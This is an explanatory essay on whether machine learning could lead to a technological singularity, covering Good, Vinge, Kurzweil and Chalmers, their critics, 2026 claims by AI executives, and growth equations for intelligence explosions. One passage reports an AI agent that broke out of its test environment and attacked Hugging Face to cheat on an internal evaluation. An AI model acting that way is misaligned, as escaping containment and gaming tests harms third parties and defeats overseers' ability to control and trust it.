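# Could machine learning lead to a technological singularity? The arguments, the timing and the consequences

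## What do people mean by a technological singularity?

A technological singularity is a supposed point in history after which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and technical progress becomes too fast for people to follow or foresee. The term comes from mathematics and physics. Mathematicians call a point singular when an equation stops giving a usable value there, often because some quantity would become infinite, and physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where their theories stop working. The idea of a technological singularity dates from the 1950s, and for decades it was discussed mainly by science fiction writers, futurists and a small number of computer scientists. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said in public that the singularity was close or had already begun, though they were not all talking about the same event.

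### How machine learning makes a system

Nearly all of today's AI comes from machine learning. Engineers set up a program, usually a neural network, with a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. They then use a procedure called training to find good values for the parameters, rather than writing rules for the task themselves. For example, a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is trained to predict the next word in a stretch of text. The procedure compares each prediction with the actual next word and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After an enormous number of these corrections, the network can write, translate and program. Developers usually then train the model further by having it attempt problems, such as proofs or pieces of software, and strengthening whatever led to answers that passed a check.

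The quality of the result depends on data (the examples), computing power (which limits the size of the network and the number of corrections) and algorithms (the design of the network and the training procedure). Better algorithms reach the same ability with less computing power, a gain that researchers call algorithmic efficiency. Developers don't write a model's skills into it by hand, so they find out what a new model can do largely by testing it. Since algorithms are ideas written as code, a model that is good enough at research and programming can help to improve them. This possibility is the main reason people connect machine learning with a singularity.

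Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks, although authors set different thresholds for it. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to make its own successors, each of which contributes more than the last. If this loop makes AI capability grow at a rapidly accelerating pace, the result is an intelligence explosion, but a weak loop might only keep progress at its usual speed.

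### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technology is second-hand. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be leading up to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The only record of this conversation is that one sentence, in Ulam's words rather than von Neumann's. It gives no date or mechanism for the singularity and does not mention thinking machines. It comes straight after a remark by von Neumann that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science, so the conversation may have ranged well beyond technology.

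The idea that machines would overtake people had a separate history. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas (Muehlhauser, 2012), quotes Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that thinking machines would probably outstrip human powers soon after they appeared, and expected them to take control at some stage. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) described how machines could overtake people. A machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Good guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, a prediction that has held up well. He declined to guess what principles the later machines, designed by other machines, would devise.

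Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, combined the two lines of thought at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the word for the point at which people have to throw out their existing models because "a new reality rules." He thought von Neumann had still been speaking of normal progress, whereas he himself considered greater-than-human intelligence essential. Without it, he argued, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He used an analogy with animals to explain why we could not foresee what lay beyond the singularity. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, which has to try things out in the world. Minds that ran such experiments much faster again would be roughly as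 far beyond us as we are beyond animals, and we should expect to understand them about as well as animals understand us. Vinge reported that science fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate honestly.

Later retellings of Vinge's essay tend to omit that AI was only one of his routes to the singularity. He thought computer networks might also "wake up" together with their users, people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the brain itself. Retellings also tend to omit his description of what the world would look like if he was wrong. Engineers would fail to automate the growing complexity of hardware design, computing power would level off, and people would own some very powerful machines, but the runaway would never start. He thought this would probably look like a golden age and would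 also be an end of progress.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the term in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. According to *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), Kurzweil agreed with Vinge that machine intelligence would surpass that of humanity, but added that people would overcome the limits of their bodies and brains by merging with the machines through nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces. He predicted this merger for around 2045 and kept that date in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Vinge had also considered a merger, but only as one of several possible paths, whereas it is central to Kurzweil's view. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil still describes AI as something humans made to expand how they think, and therefore as part of who they are. On that view, people would not simply be left behind, because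 they would be part of the intelligence that moves ahead.

Writers soon began to conflate these meanings. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, introduce Good's intelligence explosion and add that later authors, including Vinge and Kurzweil, called the same thing the singularity. That summary leaves out important differences. Vinge allowed for routes that don't involve AI, and Kurzweil's merger has no counterpart in Good's mechanism. Yudkowsky himself pointed out in 2007 that the definitions conflict. Kurzweil extends present trends past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict what happens next, which Vinge said nobody would be able to do.

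### Three claims in one word

The word "singularity" combines the claims that machines will surpass people, that progress will accelerate, and that the future will become unforeseeable. Most of the writers above believed at least two of these claims and assumed that they would come true together, though they don't have to.

Machines that surpass people, accelerating progress and an unpredictable future could each occur without the other two, as three imagined cases from medicine show. In the first, a machine designs drugs better than any chemist alive, but every drug still has to go through ten years of trials in patients. New treatments reach the pharmacy at about the old rate, and a health ministry can plan for them. In the second, the machines are only as good as an average chemist, but there are more of them every year and the trials get quicker too. Treatments arrive faster and faster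 without any superhuman mind, and the ministry can still plan for them if the yearly count follows a steady curve. In the third, there are no such machines and research continues at its usual speed, but somebody happens to discover a cheap pill that stops ageing. Nobody could say what families, pensions or politics would look like fifty years later.

Vinge would not have called the second or third of these worlds a singularity, though von Neumann, going by Ulam's sentence, might have used the name for the second. Even if machines surpass people and progress accelerates out of control, it is unclear how much of their ability to predict the future people would lose. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a collection of posts from an online debate, one contributor answered the animal analogy by arguing that ants cannot follow human thought but can still predict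 some of what humans do. People might likewise draw simple, correct conclusions about minds far beyond their own.

### The word in 2026

Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity." In May, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference by saying that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity." Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, reports that Hassabis and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) quotes it alongside his forecast that AGI was still up to four years off, so he was placing the singularity in the future. At Stanford in June, he said that in ten years people would realise where they had been standing (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

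Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further in July, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the remark alongside news from the previous week. An agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Musk replied to a post about recent AI advances, including that incident, by repeating that the singularity was here. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group disagreed because the models had been pursuing a task that humans gave them and OpenAI could still shut them down. In his view, a real singularity would include AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself. That is a fair concern, but it is an additional requirement, because a machine could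 surpass people and speed up science without ever choosing a goal of its own.

The later announcements emphasized speed. In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors that the world had entered the singularity on January 1st, while conceding that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Kahn reports that since January the company had seen new-customer sign-ups rise 50% in a year and incorporations through its service for founding companies more than double. These figures are evidence of a surge in new firms, but they would look the same if AI were merely very useful. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the fullest statement in October, to a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) says the singularity has begun, by which he means a drastic rise in the pace of science and technology,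 to where humans find it hard to keep up. He quotes Vinge in support, but the quoted passage begins with greater-than-human intelligence driving progress, whereas Clark's examples (AI contributing core insights to proofs, identifying drug candidates, operating laboratory equipment) are of machines working at the frontier of science, sometimes on their own and often alongside people.

Clark's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the word and prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. His objection to a related term, AGI, may help explain why. Business Insider reported that in 2024 he said he preferred "powerful AI" because AGI had too much science fiction about it, and that he warned against treating practical technical goals in religious terms. Even so, in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that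 AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if the exponential continues, which he called uncertain. "Exponential" makes a different kind of claim from "singularity". It describes a curve whose growth rate people can measure and which may bend, and it doesn't imply a point beyond which forecasting fails.

### A smooth curve or a break

Altman had set out his own version a year before the podcast, in a June 2025 essay called *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole past which nothing can return. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the phrase to mean the point where AI begins to improve itself, but Altman's claim was more modest. He wrote that scientists were using existing tools to do AI research faster, and he called this a "larval version of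 recursive self-improvement", distinct from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. The rest of the essay describes how people get used to such advances. They are amazed when AI writes a beautiful paragraph, and very quickly they ask when it will write the novel. "Wonders become routine, and then table stakes," Altman wrote. He also predicted that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes.

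This follows from how exponential growth works. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every year. In ten years it will be about a thousand times what it is today, and ten years ago it was about a thousandth. The same is true from any year, so the curve always looks steep ahead and flat behind, as Altman says, and no year stands out as the one when everything changed. He concludes that the singularity "happens bit by bit". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, saw Altman's essay as an attempt to persuade readers that all would be well, when he thought that by default it would not. Smooth growth could lead to either outcome.

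Kurzweil's singularity, as Quiroz-Gutierrez presents it, is by contrast an unmistakable break, in which machines overtake humanity and progress becomes impossible to predict. But the two views overlap, since Kurzweil also reasons from smooth exponential curves and Altman also expects a merger, though a slow one. They differ mostly in that Kurzweil reserves the term for a threshold that is still ahead, while Altman applies it to the whole curve. Altman can therefore count each new ability as a sign that the singularity is under way, which also makes his claim hard to test. On December 6th 2026, less than five months after saying we were in the singularity, he said we were on the eve of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*), even though AI had not become less capable in between.

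Whether the singularity has begun depends on the definition. If the word means progress too fast for people to follow, it has plausibly begun in at least one field, mathematics. In October OpenAI posted 722 AI-written papers on more than 370 open problems, and Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or even years to work through them. If it means that machines have surpassed people, as Vinge required, the answer depends on how many tasks they must be better at. Musk can truthfully say that AI is superhuman at many things. But people still choose the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure, as Axios noted in August, and neither Hassabis nor Amodei claimed in 2026 that AI already matched people at everything. The people announcing the singularity give the least support to the third claim, that the future has become unforeseeable, because they still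 make forecasts. Altman said in December that the order of the coming inventions would probably be very unpredictable but that the trend "seems certain at this point", which he could not say if the future were as opaque as Vinge described.

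## Why would a machine smarter than people speed up further progress?

I. J. Good's 1965 paper made famous the idea that machines better than people at designing machines would set off an intelligence explosion, but he had described it earlier. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to work on an even better one, and an "explosion" would follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described a route. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times as much, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would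 happen in 1978.

### Good's argument in steps

The 1965 version takes up only a few sentences. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs like this:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any person could.
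4. Those machines would be better designers in turn, so the process repeats.
5. Machine intelligence would therefore explode and leave human intelligence far behind.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of such loops, points out that Good left step 4 implicit. Steps 2 and 3 are hard to dispute, because a machine worse than people at designing machines wouldn't count as ultraintelligent. That leaves step 1 and the jump from step 4 to step 5 open to dispute.

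For step 1, Good guessed at the cost without giving a calculation. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought that if people could build one, they could probably get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He had also conceded in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he bet against it. For step 5, he didn't say how much better each machine would be than its designer, or how long the design work would take.

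### Chalmers's stricter version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which part was wrong. In his terms, "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

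1. **Equivalence:** there will be AI before long.
2. **Extension:** if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. **Amplification:** if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion allows much more time than most talk of a singularity does.

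Chalmers supports the equivalence premise partly by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. The extension premise holds if people reach human-level AI by what he calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at it doesn't make our children more intelligent. Copying a brain into software isn't clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point a better copy is only a more faithful one. Chalmers thought machine learning would be extendible, because if it produced a human-level system, people would probably soon improve the learning algorithm and extend the training.

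The amplification premise makes Good's repeated step exact. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If it is also a proportionately better designer, it can build a machine at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. The 49th machine in this series would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started it. This argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the gains instead halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no machine in the series would be more than about 21% more intelligent than those people. The thesis has to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, and only for one type of system that we can build.

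Chalmers also gives a version of the argument for readers who doubt that "intelligence" is a single measurable thing. It requires that systems with more of some ability can build systems with still more of it, and that other abilities people care about improve along with it. His example of such an ability is programming. If better programs can write better programs, and some kind of reasoning improves along with programming, both will improve explosively. If little else improves with programming, the result will be systems that are extraordinary at programming but not much better at other things.

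Chalmers uses "defeaters" to mean whatever stops people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage or a ban. The word doesn't cover everything that might prevent a singularity, because that would make the argument empty. A failure of the proportionality thesis doesn't count, for example, because it would mean the capacity was never there. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, such as people deciding not to go on, or machines seeing no advantage in creating their successors. When he raised the possibility of a government ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States wouldn't impose one, since a foreign power might then get there first.

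### How AI researchers expect the loop to start

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of research projects while people set the direction, and finally runs whole cycles of research by itself. One company researcher thought a model that was really good at coding would already be most of the way to doing machine learning research. This is close to Chalmers's version, with programming as the self-reinforcing ability.

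Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Computing power was the limit that came up most often. Fifteen participants also distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what is worth researching, and many expected the deciding to be harder. Two of them said this was because of validation, since a machine can produce any number of ideas but someone or something has to pick out the good ones.

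Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason was that it would make every other AI risk worse, followed by the fear that regulation and human understanding would fall behind. These answers are weaker evidence of how likely an explosion is, since people can reasonably worry about something with a modest chance of happening.

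Most researchers at the leading companies thought incremental improvements would get there, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Everyone at the companies said their colleagues discussed the subject regularly, but one PhD student said that raising it in a university could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers attributed this disagreement to their first-hand experience of how fast the systems improve. But the companies also attract believers and have investors to impress, while academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and they remember decades of broken promises about AI. Any of these could explain the split, so it's weak evidence for either side.

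The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited. They found some candidates by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", others at workshops on topics such as self-improving models, and the rest through contacts and recommendations. They looked for critics, but people who had thought little about the subject were unlikely to be included. The comparison between companies and universities is based on seven current company researchers and nine academics. One author devised the categories for the analysis, and the AI model Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts, including the one on risk. The interviews also took place before the advances of 2026, so some participants may have changed their minds.

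### Is a smarter machine a better designer?

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but not runaway growth. One of his main objections is that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. He noted that deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but this progress had not helped to improve deep learning. People had to improve the deep learning algorithms, and they did so slowly. Humans also find it much easier to learn a particular task than to get better at learning in general. Walsh is objecting to the extension premise, and he quotes Chalmers's sentence about improving the learning algorithm as an example of the mistake.

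Walsh objected that skill at one task doesn't automatically carry over to improving AI. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. He still considered this probably the strongest of Walsh's objections, and his reply applies only once a superintelligence exists. Developments since 2016 support a better reply. Unlike a speech recognizer, a system that can program can do some AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists AI systems that have found a faster way to multiply matrices, helped to write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve AI step by step. Walsh was right that the carryover isn't automatic, but improving AI consists partly of tasks, and machines have learned some of them. How much of the work they now do is an empirical question.

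Walsh also asked why human intelligence should be the tipping point. It is a range on a scale that runs from cockroaches upwards, and nobody has shown that it is high enough to start the process. This too is an objection to the extension premise, and a fair one to anybody who assumes the human level is special. Chalmers doesn't need that assumption. He allows that a system well below human level overall could start the loop if it were good at improving itself or designing other systems, so the relevant threshold is competence at AI research.

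Walsh's third argument is that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This is an objection to predicting a singularity from processor speeds alone, but it does not weaken the amplification premise, because Chalmers had already stipulated that extra speed is not extra intelligence. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that an artificial mind might also surpass ours in quality, by representing the world in more powerful ways.

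François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, raised a different objection in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Good's machine is smarter than any one person, but no one person could build an AI. Billions of people did it together over a very long time, with the help of books, computers and mathematics. So a machine could be smarter than every individual alive and still be no more able than any of them to build its own successor. This objection challenges the move from step 1 to step 3 of Good's argument, which should arguably compare the machine with civilization rather than with the cleverest human.

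Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that an intelligence explosion is possible, answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He pointed out that groups of people often combine their intelligence badly. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch in three days by playing against itself, and surpassed everything that human players had worked out and written down. But a program can use the rules of Go to determine at once who has won, while testing a new idea in AI research may take an expensive experiment. The interviewees who worried about validation had this kind of problem in mind.

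A simpler answer is that the machine can use the same books, computers and mathematics as everyone else, so it doesn't have to outdo civilization alone. Its owners can also copy it, an advantage that Yampolskiy lists. If there are enough computers to run the copies, a system that matches one good researcher can become a thousand.

Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when you average over all possible problems. If he is right, Good's definition makes no sense, and neither do Chalmers's comparisons between systems. Yudkowsky replied that after a coin lands heads a thousand times in a row, most people would bet on heads again. Averaged over every conceivable sequence, that bet gains nothing, because a thousand heads followed by tails is just as common as a thousand and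 one heads. But in the real world patterns tend to continue, so a mind that can spot more kinds of pattern will solve more problems. Yudkowsky seems right at least that the theorem can't settle the matter. Chollet also called AI systems "hyper specialized", citing ones that play Go or classify images, but that description is much less convincing now that one language model can write, translate and program.

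Chollet asked why, if intelligence is so powerful, people with very high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that humans are all minor variations on one design. The smartest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but it would have been wrong to infer from this that humans would never walk on the Moon. The limits of human geniuses therefore don't imply a general limit on what intelligence can do, though this doesn't establish how much more a mind far beyond ours could do.

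### Do the gains shrink?

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument, since they would break the proportionality thesis. Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, tried to show with a simulation that they are unavoidable. The simulated field has 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers work one after another with the same amount of effort available, and each takes the most valuable set of discoveries still available. The first researcher collects 801 points on average, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet then modelled an AI that uses each discovery to speed up its own work. In this model, the discoveries lose value faster than the AI gains speed, so its progress dwindles to nothing.

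However, the model assumes a fixed stock of discoveries, so they would eventually run out. Chollet acknowledged that an infinite stock would give a different result, and that a large enough stock of big discoveries could allow exponential progress for a time. That might be long enough for machines to far surpass people.

Yampolskiy objected that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on has no upper limit, but it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10, so growth without a limit may still be much too slow to look like an explosion.

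In *The Singularity*, Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argued that this is far too little evidence for the thesis. It is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. It also doesn't show whether Turing's machines were any good at designing machines. These criticisms are convincing. The proportionality thesis may be true over some range, but the Turing example is hardly any evidence for it.

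Thorstad also cites evidence from other fields that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity in the industry fell by a factor of eighteen, and companies made up for it with enormous increases in staff and spending. Thorstad argues that artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

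The best reply uses his own definition, in which falling research productivity means that a fixed amount of research achieves less and less. In an intelligence explosion the amount of research isn't fixed, because every improvement in AI adds to it. The chip industry kept up exponential progress for decades by adding more research, but it had to hire people to do so. The examples of Turing and the drug industry can't settle whether AI could add research faster than the problems get harder.

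Thorstad also argues against the amplification premise on the grounds that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. If intelligence responds to computing power in the same way, accelerating growth in intelligence would need enormous growth in hardware. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are built so that every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Walsh and Chalmers both noticed that any claim about exponential intelligence has this weakness, and it affects claims against an explosion as much as claims for one.

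Thorstad argues against the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such a strong claim needs extraordinary evidence and doesn't have it. He is much less worried about research that takes AI "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we have now. Someone who expects the loop to make AI progress several times faster for a few years can accept most of his paper.

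### What if one part won't speed up?

A loop can also stall because one part of it can't be sped up. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, Chollet called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but said that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. AI research includes steps, such as building chip factories and generating power, that even a brilliant program can't finish overnight. Chollet and Thorstad both dispute the amplification premise, in particular the idea that each round of improvement will quickly follow the last.

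Yudkowsky asked his readers to imagine AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster but who had only ordinary computers to work with. He thought progress might then be 50 times faster. The numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how the outcome could fall between the two positions. Even by a believer's estimate, bottlenecks would remove 95% of the speed-up, yet researchers would still do fifty years of research in one.

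Yudkowsky also disputed Chollet's claim that self-improving systems make only linear progress in practice, citing the world economy, which has grown exponentially despite every shortage. The example shows that people can get round bottlenecks, but economies can grow exponentially at a steady percentage without any explosion. In the same MIRI reply, Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear. He blamed human bureaucracies, which he wouldn't expect to find inside a single machine, though nobody has yet tested that expectation.

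Walsh's remaining objections concern absolute limits. Physics restricts any thinking machine, and some mathematical problems have no general method of solution. These limits would count against the amplification premise if they lay just above human intelligence. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the upper limit. Walsh agreed that there is no reason to suppose we are close to it, but saw little reason to suppose we are far from it either. A machine also doesn't have to solve the unsolvable problems to be much better than we are at the rest.

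None of these objections shows that AI can't help to improve AI, but Good's argument doesn't show that the help must compound. Even Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, written before his reply to Chollet, recast Good's claim as a question about the growth that comes from reinvesting intelligence in itself, and called it an open problem. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts even a loop whose gains soon fizzle out as recursive self-improvement. By that definition, a company has such a loop whether its AI doubles the speed of its research only once or doubles it again with every new model.

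## Under what conditions would progress run away?

A feedback loop doesn't have to run away. Better computer chips power better tools for designing chips, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, and that loop has run for decades without an explosion. To find out when an AI loop would behave differently, economists and computer scientists model how fast AI improves at each level of capability and calculate how its capability would grow over time.

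### One equation and three curves

Let A be some measure of AI capability, and let dA/dt be the speed at which it rises, in units of A per year. The usual equation is

dA/dt = k × A^p

where A^p means A to the power p. The constant k sets the general pace. The growth exponent p expresses how much the speed of progress depends on the capability AI already has. When p is 0 there is no dependence, and A goes up by the same amount every year. When p is 1, AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, so A grows by a constant percentage. This is ordinary exponential growth. When p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so the percentage rate itself keeps rising and growth is super-exponential.

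The table follows three such curves, all with k = 1 and A = 1 at the start.

| After | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 years | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 years | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 years | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 years | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year the curves are still close together. After four, the curve with p = 1.2 is 57 times as high as the exponential one, and at year five it reaches infinity. Its first doubling takes a little under eight months, and each one after that takes 13% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into five years, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1. With p = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so A keeps growing but never reaches infinity.

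A mathematical singularity is a point in time at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anybody in the field expects this to happen in reality. Researchers expect the equation to stop fitting before that point. But it could first fit over an enormous range of capabilities, in which case it would have correctly described the most important part of what happened.

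The human population once followed a curve of this kind. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) lists the doublings. From about 200 million people roughly two thousand years ago, the population took 1,100 years to double, and the next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. A larger population produced more ideas about farming, which helped feed still more people. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that over the last million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which makes p equal to 2 in the equation above. The growth rate has been falling since the 1960s, so the population stopped following this curve long before it approached infinity.

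When p is close to 1, small differences in p determine whether A ever reaches infinity, but they are almost impossible to detect. With p at 0.99, 1 and 1.01, A is about 51, 55 and 59 after four years. Only the last of these curves reaches infinity, and it takes a century. Ord warns that measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy, so if the true value of p is near 1, nobody will be able to tell from the data which side of 1 it is on.

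### Where the exponent comes from

Most recent models of the AI loop derive p from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive each of them is. λ (lambda), which is at most 1, stands for crowding. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. β (beta) stands for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of technology lowers the percentage growth rate that the same researchers achieve by about 24%.

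With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. It can keep growing at a constant percentage rate only if the number of researchers also keeps growing. Jones suggested that this happened historically, because better technology supported an exponentially growing population.

Now suppose that AI can do research as well as a person can. The amount of research labour is then the computing power available, C, multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it. If A measures that efficiency, L = C × A. Doubling algorithmic efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the computers it already has. Putting C × A in place of L gives

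dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

so p = 1 + λ − β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, p is 1.2 and progress runs away as in the last column of the table. If ideas get harder faster, with β at 0.8, p is 0.8 and it doesn't. Computing power can stay fixed throughout, which would make this a self-sustaining acceleration.

Progress therefore runs away when λ is larger than β, which means that the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research or r, is above 1. r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the two examples, r is 1.5 and 0.75. If r is above 1, each doubling of cumulative effort more than doubles the number of AI researchers, so the next doubling takes less time. Published estimates of r for AI software lie on both sides of 1.

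A company could also move some of its AI researchers out of the loop and into other work, such as safety research. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), diverting a constant share of them only delays the singularity. With λ = 0.6, diverting half the AI workforce would move the five-year date in the table to about seven and a half years. To prevent a singularity, the diverted share has to rise along with capability. In the paper's calculation for an r of about 1.39, growth slows to an ordinary exponential if 47% of the workforce is diverted by the time capability has risen tenfold, and 85% by the time it has risen a thousandfold. These figures leave out whatever the diverted researchers achieve.

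*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several AI developers who learn from one another. When improvements spread between them, progress across the whole field can become self-amplifying even if no single developer's feedback loop is strong enough on its own.

### More researchers or better ones?

Ord points out that, because A stands for efficiency here, the derivation describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, with AI researchers becoming more numerous but no more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent, and the fastest route would presumably combine greater numbers with greater intelligence.

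*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) identifies an error in the opposite direction, which is to treat research labour as just a quantity. If it were, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible, which seems right. It separates efficiency, which it likens to population growth among AI researchers, from capability, which it defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If a system can't choose a good experiment, a million copies of it may not be able to either.

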